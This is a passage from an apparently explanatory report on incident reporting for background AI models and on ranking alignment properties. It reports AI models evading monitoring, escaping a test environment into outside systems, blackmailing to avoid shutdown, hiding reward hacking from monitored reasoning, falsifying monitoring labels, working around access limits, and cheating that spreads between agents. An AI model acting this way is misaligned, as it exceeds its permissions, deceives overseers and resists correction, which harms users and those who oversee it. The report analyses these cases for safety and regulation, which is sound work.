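The threshold is easy to apply because network equipment records when service stops and how many customers it serves. A regulator could similarly require operators of background models to report any fault that causes 1,000 extra wrong decisions. In the example above, the sorter would pass that number on the fifth day, but the hospital group, grading 100 messages a day, would need about 11 days to detect the fault. A numerical threshold is useful for silent failures only if the operator also has to measure accuracy.

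### Whether AI meets the same conditions

ASRS depends on pilots recognising many of their own mistakes, trusting NASA with them, and flying in conditions similar enough that others can learn from their reports. The FCC's rules depend on automatic measurement and a clearly identified company that must report. AI outages meet most of these conditions, since software can count failed requests and many customers share the same few providers.

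Lessons from silent failures would be valuable because thousands of services may call the same model, but the people who could report these failures usually don't know that anything happened. Immunity for reporters encourages them to disclose what they know, so it can't help if nobody has noticed the fault.

US hospitals already have some of the legal protection they would need to report failures. A 2005 law lets them send reports to patient safety organisations, which analyse them confidentially, and courts generally can't use the reports in malpractice cases. For these reports to include a background model's errors, the hospital group would have to tell its nurses that a model sorts the messages and give them an easy way to flag a wrong label.

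### The rules in December 2026

In July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several US states have since passed laws of their own. The main rules for the message sorter and similar models are:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who reports to whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
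| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | The system's provider to a national market surveillance authority | Takes practical effect from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the code | The model's developer to the EU's AI Office | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
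| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or to an emergency authority in the 24-hour cases | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | The developer to a state office | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
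| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and at most 24 hours after the firm learns of it | The firm to its financial regulator | In force since January 2025 |

#### Article 73

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

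AI CERTs, a certification company, gives the reporting deadlines as two days for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible. Even a blackout like that of 2003 might not count, because on an ordinary reading a power cut isn't irreversible if engineers can restore the supply. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has widely criticised the definition's terms as vague.

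Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and access to essential services, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect before those dates. Systems already in use by then may remain exempt until their design changes significantly.

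Suppose the hospital group were in the EU and had built its sorter on a rented model. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk, but it is debatable whether that includes sorting ordinary messages. If it does, the group would probably count as the sorter's provider, so it would have to report its own failure. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft guidance lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. A month of wrong labels could therefore count as a serious incident if it seriously harmed a patient.

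The 15 days that the EU AI Act allows for reporting a serious incident start only when the provider learns of it, so a provider that never looks for incidents might never have to report any. The Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after launch. If authorities enforce that duty strictly, it may expose more silent failures than the reporting deadline does.

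Many other background models will fall outside Article 73. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, AI used only for purposes such as automation or service efficiency, with no safety role, isn't a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Being a safety component is one of the main ways AI qualifies as high-risk. A company might classify a model as a convenience and discover only after a failure that people's safety depended on it.

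#### The code of practice

Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds reporting deadlines, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Developers must also keep track of relevant information throughout a model's life, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

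In 2026, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had spent two months passing messages to one another on a dormant German wiki, in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI eventually filed an EU incident report. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that none of the monitoring in place had caught the agents, and that the EU code sets no clear deadline for reporting misbehaviour that hasn't been shown to cause harm. Outside researchers could find these posts because they were public, but they couldn't find a sorting model's wrong labels, which would be in a private database.

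The thresholds also depend on the model's capability rather than on how many services use it. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026) that a threshold based on training computation may miss smaller systems that are deeply integrated into critical infrastructure. Message sorters often use small models to save money, so such a threshold could miss many of them.

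If the sorter did run on a covered model, the model's developer might know about a bug but not that a hospital used the model to find emergencies. The hospital group might know that patients had been harmed without knowing about the bug. Someone would have to connect the bug to the harm before either could file a useful report. The Digital Omnibus keeps a rule that may help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs. The hospital group could use that agreement to require prompt notice of any bug that might change the model's answers.

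#### California and New York

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

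Arnold and Llerena apply the definition to an event in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under these laws. If so, a month of wrong labels almost certainly wouldn't have to be reported either. Even if the labels led to many deaths, they might not qualify, because the catastrophic-risk category covers events such as help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade control, not ordinary misclassification.

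The laws also apply only to developers of frontier models, so the hospital group would have no duty to report.

#### DORA

DORA comes closest to covering a silent failure, although it applies only to financial firms. An incident that affects a critical service is normally "major" if it passes at least two of several thresholds, none of which requires an injury. The thresholds include a duration of more than 24 hours, costs of more than €100,000 and an effect on more than 10% of the service's clients.

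Suppose a bank handles 500,000 card payments a day, and a fault makes its fraud check wrongly block an extra 0.2% of them, or 1,000 a day. If each blocked payment costs the bank €5 in support calls and lost fees, the total passes €100,000 after 20 days. By then the fault has also lasted more than 24 hours, so the bank would have to report it if the fraud check supports a critical service. Customers whose cards stop working are likely to complain, so the bank is more likely to notice the fault than the hospital group is to notice its own.

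A fraud check that lets too many bad payments through can be hard to recognise as faulty, because the bank may blame the extra fraud on a new wave of criminals. DORA's four-hour reporting deadline starts only after the bank recognises a technology incident and classifies it as major, so it doesn't limit how long the fault can go unnoticed.

### Voluntary records favour visible events

Public databases cover more kinds of event than the laws do. The OECD monitor searches news stories, and the AI Incident Database relies on editors and volunteers who collect public accounts, mostly from the press, so both favour events that journalists can see. A chatbot outage can produce thousands of complaints and several articles within an hour, but harm to six patients from wrong labels would probably produce neither.

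Status pages have the same bias, because companies usually update them when errors rise or users complain. Postmortems can be much more informative. Anthropic's 2025 account of its three bugs, for example, gave details that an outsider could not have discovered. But a company can only write a postmortem about a fault it has found, and it can choose whether to publish it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary policy for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. It accompanied six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The policy was a useful step, but it wouldn't necessarily cover a server fault that makes a well-behaved model give wrong answers. Misalignment and server faults can both leave a patient's message waiting too long.

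Incident databases are still useful for learning how systems fail. The hospital group could read reports about other medical software and test its sorter for the same faults. But a lack of reports about message sorters would be very weak evidence that they work well.

### Why a count isn't a rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × incidents per use × share of incidents that people report

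Suppose a database contains 10 incidents involving a model in one year and 20 in the next. The model seems to have become more dangerous. But if use grew from one billion calls to four billion, reported incidents fell from 10 per billion calls to 5. Now suppose that people reported 20% of incidents in the first year and 10% in the second:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 10 | 20 |
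| Calls | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Reported incidents per billion calls | 10 | 5 |
| Share of incidents reported | 20% | 10% |
| Actual incidents | 50 | 200 |
| Actual incidents per billion calls | 50 | 50 |

The number of reports doubled and the reported rate halved, but the model was as dangerous as before. If an operator moves a model from chat to the background, people will probably report a smaller share of its incidents, which could make the model look safer.

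Pan and colleagues use incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. They recommend that reporting systems record exposure with each incident, such as hours of work or the number of calls to other software. Companies already count calls for billing, so recording them would be fairly easy. Estimating the share of incidents that people report would require an independent check, such as a random sample of graded outputs.

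Regulators lack basic counts of safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many safety incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected. The answers would be easier to interpret alongside a measure of how much work the models did in the same period.

ASRS has the same limitation despite its size, because its reports are voluntary. Aviation also has good records of flights and accidents, so regulators can calculate accident rates from those and use ASRS mainly to find out what goes wrong.

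### Liability, confidentiality and over-reporting

Companies reasonably fear that lawyers will use their reports against them. A hospital group that reports six injuries, for example, may be giving evidence to those patients' lawyers. Aviation's immunity is narrower than many companies might want, since it protects a pilot from certain penalties but still lets an injured passenger sue the airline. A similar rule for AI could keep a report out of court without hiding the underlying records or removing anyone's right to compensation.

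Confidentiality is a stronger reason to limit publication than to limit reporting. A report might contain patients' messages or describe an attack that still works. The hospital group could remove the messages and send the rest of the report to a regulator, which could warn other customers about the fault without naming the group. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

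The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that broad definitions could bury serious incidents under minor ones, and that short deadlines could produce unreliable reports. The forum's members are large AI companies that would benefit from narrow reporting duties, but over-reporting is a real risk. If the hospital group had to report every wrong label, it would file 500 reports a day even when the sorter was working normally.

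The forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses, like those in aviation. Its own channel is for AI developers and focuses on large-scale risks, so a nurse couldn't use it to report a wrong label. Arnold and Llerena want to require reports for a wider range of events, but would keep many of the reports short and allow more time for those that aren't urgent. These positions are partly compatible, since a company could send a brief notice as soon as it discovers a serious fault and explain the cause later, as in the FCC's system.

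For background models, reporting changes in the error rate would make more sense than reporting individual mistakes. The hospital group could declare in advance that its sorter mislabels about 5% of messages, and notify the regulator and the model's developer if graded samples show a sustained rise. A month at 7% would then produce one report instead of 21,000, and the group wouldn't have to prove which patients the fault had harmed. However, this would penalise groups that measure honestly if those that graded no messages had nothing to report. The rule would have to require a minimum number of graded messages, which would be a significant cost for a small clinic.

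## Which alignment properties matter most when nobody reads the outputs

Incident reports and graded samples reveal a background model's faults only after a delay. To decide which alignment properties matter most in the meantime, an operator can ask how much harm would follow if a property failed in every deployment at once and nobody noticed. For each property, the harm is roughly:

calls per day × share that go wrong because the property fails × average harm per wrong call × days until someone notices

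Which alignment properties matter most depends on what the model can do. The hospital group's message sorter can only return a label. Suppose the group also runs a booking agent that reads patients' requests and changes the appointment calendar without anyone checking.

| Property | Effect of failure in the sorter | Effect of failure in the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest signalling of failure | Guesses look like sound labels, and other faults stay hidden | The agent reports bookings it never made |
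| Staying within granted authority | Little, because it can only return a label | It changes records it has no permission to touch |
| Ignoring instructions hidden in data | Some patients jump the queue | One message could cancel other patients' appointments |
| Predictable behaviour on unusual input | Rare emergencies wait | Odd requests lead to wrong bookings |
| Accepting interruption | None, because the queue software can stop calling it | Little, unless the agent can keep itself running |
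| Resistance to flattery | Patients who play down their symptoms wait | Little |
| Pleasant tone | None | Little |

The table lists the properties in rough order of importance for background models in general. The order is a judgement, and unusual input would come second for the sorter alone.

### Honest signalling of failure

A model signals failure honestly if it reports when it can't do a task or hasn't done it. This property matters most because it helps people notice other faults sooner.

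Suppose the sorter normally returns "cannot tell" on 200 messages a day, and a fault makes it misjudge another 200 a day. If it mislabels all of them, the nurses' daily sample takes about 11 days to reveal the fault, and by then 2,200 messages have wrong labels. If it instead returns "cannot tell" on half of them, the daily count rises from 200 to 300. That count normally varies by chance by only about 14 in either direction, so a simple program could raise an alarm the same day, after about 100 wrong labels.

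Losing this property can look like an improvement. If a new version always guessed, nurses would have 200 fewer messages to read each day, and a manager might welcome the change.

Training can also damage honest signalling by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for *reward hacking* to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

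| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer computed from the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking.

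If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A monitor that counted hacking terms would have recorded a large improvement while silent hacks quadrupled. One small run can't show how common this is, but the hospital group could make a similar mistake if it trained its sorter to return "cannot tell" less often.

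Models sometimes give false signals. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from July 2026 in which models from several developers misbehaved, including by falsifying labels used to monitor AI. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that models have tried to cover up disallowed actions. He also warns that written reasoning may reveal less as models improve, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps.

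### Authority and interruption

A model stays within its authority if it uses only the access and takes only the actions its operator has allowed. The booking agent may change the calendar, but it shouldn't open patients' test results, even if it finds a password.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

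Milder cases are more relevant to background work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. The known cases had minimal real-world impact. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the findings (2026), most were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, where the model couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. If this happened in a background service, the operator would see only that the task was finished.

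An agent can also keep too strictly to its assigned job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. In one task, the agents and teams had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient.

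Each agent or team had to choose between safety and cost because none could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

The teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But on a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict the gap from a model's general ability or from its results on another task.

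Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program or to fix a harm they had found. Across all five models, single agents' catch rate was 24 points higher than that of teams. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This explanation worked less well for the recommender. The study covered only Claude models, and another Claude model judged the transcripts.

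Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, helped most when the manager also wrote a safety specification. Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help, and neither did requiring agents to refer safety concerns to the manager. On this evidence, someone needs the authority to fix problems anywhere in the program, even if every agent can report them.

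*Accepting interruption* means that a model lets authorised people stop, change or replace it. A failure to do so causes no harm until someone tries to intervene, so a clean incident record is no evidence that the model would accept interruption. The hospital group could test this by stopping the booking agent halfway through tasks on a copy of the calendar.

Not resisting shutdown ranks low for most background models, because the operator can cut off their access. It would rank first for an agent that could stop the operator from doing so, since every other fault would then last longer. In tests with fictional scenarios, some older models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that training an experimental model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its blackmail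 rate from 65% to 19%.

### Instructions and examples hidden in data

A background model often reads text from strangers, and some of that text may contain instructions. If the model follows them, an attacker can choose when it fails. If one phrase tricks a model that 1,000 hospital groups use, the attacker can send that phrase to all of them on the same morning.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that an example in the text can be enough, even without an instruction. In 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, Vaid gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and agents could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. They could also report that the test was faulty.

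When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat listed there as "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Telling agents that the record only described what teammates had done barely helped. For GPT-4.1, it reduced cheating from 86% to 80%.

Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated. An operator who keeps rejected work where other agents can read it may be spreading the cheating.

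Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each shown the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results show that one copy's output can trigger the same behaviour in another, but not how often such cheating starts in real services.

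### Unusual input and whether training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so its behaviour on unusual input depends on how well its training generalises. Background work may involve such input. Kutasov and colleagues found that nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools, and they think this largely explains why the models misbehaved when they had tools.

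They tested several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, using fictional scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. "Tokens" in the table measure the amount of training text.

| Additional training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the model behaved well | 15% |
| About the same amount, with responses that explained the ethical reasons | About 3% |
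| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users about their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on the advice, which consisted only of chat, improved behaviour in scenarios where the model acted by itself with tools, and produced the best overall score on a broader audit. Training on scenarios like the test improved behaviour elsewhere much less, so an operator who saw only the test scores would have overestimated how safe the model had become.

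Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, was less optimistic seven months later. He wrote that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports better results for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. AI agents developed training methods whose benefits extended to a test the agents hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic notes that the study didn't test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

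These findings are compatible. Training can carry over well, especially when it teaches reasons as well as actions, but developers can't yet count on it. Chen and colleagues worked on failures that public tests already measure, but a flaw that appears only when a model sorts hospital messages may have no such test.

In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If the hospital group's prompt calls its model "Booking Assistant", the group should run its safety tests with that prompt rather than rely on the developer's results.

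### What matters more in conversation

Tone matters in a chat, where a cold reply may discourage a distressed person from asking for help, but not in background work. Clear explanations still have some use there because they help engineers investigate faults.

Resistance to flattery is harder to rank. It matters greatly in a chat, where a person may stop taking a medicine because the model agreed with them, though readers can at least notice the flattery. It also matters when a model sorts patients' messages, because the model might accept a patient's own explanation for chest pain. The hospital group should include such messages in its tests.

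### The argument from shared dispositions

A *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a particular way to particular inputs. The reason for imagining that a property fails everywhere at once is an argument with four premises:

- Copies of a model have the same weights, so they share its dispositions, including harmful ones.
- A harmful disposition may depend on a trigger so rare that testing doesn't reveal it.
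- Many copies can meet the same trigger at about the same time.
- Nobody reads the outputs, so nobody intervenes after the first few failures.

A rare flaw can cause harm in many places before anyone reacts. The trigger could be a date, a phrase from the news, a change to a common file format, or text that an attacker sends to thousands of services. Vaid's experiments suggest it could also be output from another copy of the model.

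Suppose services make a billion calls a day to one model, and a flaw in the model causes one call in ten million to *misfire*, or produce a harmful output. That is 100 misfires a day, or 36,500 a year. If the flaw is instead triggered only on one date, all 36,500 happen on that day, but the yearly average is the same.

Testing would probably miss either pattern. If the misfires were spread evenly, a test of one million calls would have about a 10% chance of including one. If they all depended on a date, the same test would find none unless it used that date.

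Operators might not notice the bad day even while it was happening. If 100,000 operators each made 10,000 calls, they would average 0.365 misfires each. About 69% would have none, and only about 5% would have more than one. Only someone who could combine evidence from many operators, such as the model's developer, would be able to see the pattern.

But 36,500 misfires are not necessarily a disaster. If the model sorted messages with an ordinary error rate of 5%, it would produce 50 million wrong labels every day, and the misfires would add less than 0.1%. The outcome would be catastrophic only if something made these failures much worse than ordinary mistakes:

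- The model takes actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting records or sending money abroad.
- The misfires hit the same target, such as one country's payment system, and overwhelm the people who would repair the damage.
- The fallback uses the same model, or one with the same flaw.
- The trigger is common on the day. If it appeared in 1% of calls and always caused a misfire, there would be 10 million.

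### Whether safeguards break the chain

Critics could reply that copies work in varied contexts, have limited permissions and operate under monitoring. Each of these would reduce the 36,500 misfires, as some invented figures show:

| Safeguard | Harmful misfires on the bad day |
|---|---|
| None | 36,500 |
| In 90% of deployments, the context prevents the flaw from acting | 3,650 |
| Permissions block 99% of the harmful actions | 365 |
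| Monitoring stops the model after an hour, with misfires spread evenly over the day | About 1,500 |
| All three, if they fail independently | 1 or 2 |

Together, the safeguards nearly eliminate the problem, but only if they fail independently.

Context affects behaviour. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when their instructions left out that statement and their shared record was empty. Differences between prompts could therefore confine a flaw to some deployments. But many companies copy the same prompt templates, so one sentence could trigger the same flaw in many deployments.

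Working permissions can stop a harmful action whatever the model's disposition. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. One outside partner had built all four evaluations. When one supplier builds boundaries for many customers, those boundaries can share a flaw, so their failures may not be independent.

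The cases also show how slow monitoring can be. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January 2026, only after discovering in August that the search had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and selected 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. This found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Searching months later can only prevent a repeat. If scheduled jobs sent most of the affected calls just after midnight, even a monitor that reacted within an hour would be too late.

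A monitor that runs on the same model as the service may share the flaw, so the trigger that causes the misfires could also stop the monitor from recognising them. With the figures above, about 37 harmful misfires would then get through instead of one or two. The replies therefore weaken the argument considerably but don't refute it. The argument becomes weaker still if the operator uses a monitor that runs on a different model, or fixed rules that don't use a model.

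### Conflicts between properties

Stopping when unsure can conflict with the need to keep a service running. Suppose a new infection produces symptoms that the sorter doesn't recognise, and it returns "cannot tell" on 30% of messages. Nurses at the hospital group would have 3,000 extra messages to read, which would take 25 hours at 120 an hour. Other hospitals with the same model would have the same problem that day, so a cautious disposition can cause a correlated failure too.

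Whether a system should stop depends on whether stopping would do more harm than a mistake. The booking agent should stop before it cancels 200 appointments, because the patients can keep their old times while someone checks. The sorter should give each message its best label, with a separate warning if the label is uncertain. Nurses could then read the flagged messages in order of apparent urgency, and the warnings would still show that something unusual was happening.

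Using a single model makes testing easier and the treatment of similar patients more uniform, but one trigger can affect everyone. If four unrelated models each handled a quarter of the billion calls, and each had an equally rare flaw triggered on a different date, there would be four days with about 9,100 misfires each instead of one with 36,500. The yearly total wouldn't fall, and operators would have four models to test. Using several models is worth more when a large failure on one day does much more damage than four smaller ones.

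Operators need diversity in only some properties. It helps if two sorters misjudge different messages, but both should report failure by returning "cannot tell" in the same format, and both should refuse to follow instructions hidden in messages.

### The case for system design over dispositions

A stronger objection to the ranking is that operators should worry less about a model's dispositions and more about the system around it. Engineers can read and test a list of permissions, but they can't read a disposition from a model's weights. A model that can only return one of three labels can't delete a record, however badly its developer trained it.

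The studies offer some support for this view. Srinivasan and colleagues got very different results from the same model by changing how the agents divided the work. Vaid traced a large difference in cheating to one sentence in the instructions. According to PyTorchKR's summary, Anthropic thinks clearer statements of targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of its models' unintended actions.

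But the model matters as well. Most of the models in Vaid's experiments cheated much more often after seeing an accepted cheat, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Permissions also can't prevent harm from actions that the job requires. An agent allowed to use the label "routine" can apply it to a patient with chest pain, and an agent allowed to cancel appointments can cancel the wrong one.

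Permissions limit the worst that a model can do, and its dispositions affect how often it does harm within that limit. The hospital group should rely mainly on permissions to limit what its booking agent can reach, and on outside controls to stop it. The group has to rely more on the model itself for honest signalling and sensible behaviour on unusual messages, because no access setting can make a model report that it is guessing. When choosing between two sorters of similar accuracy, the group should test both on messages that contain too little information to judge, and prefer the one that returns "cannot tell" more often.
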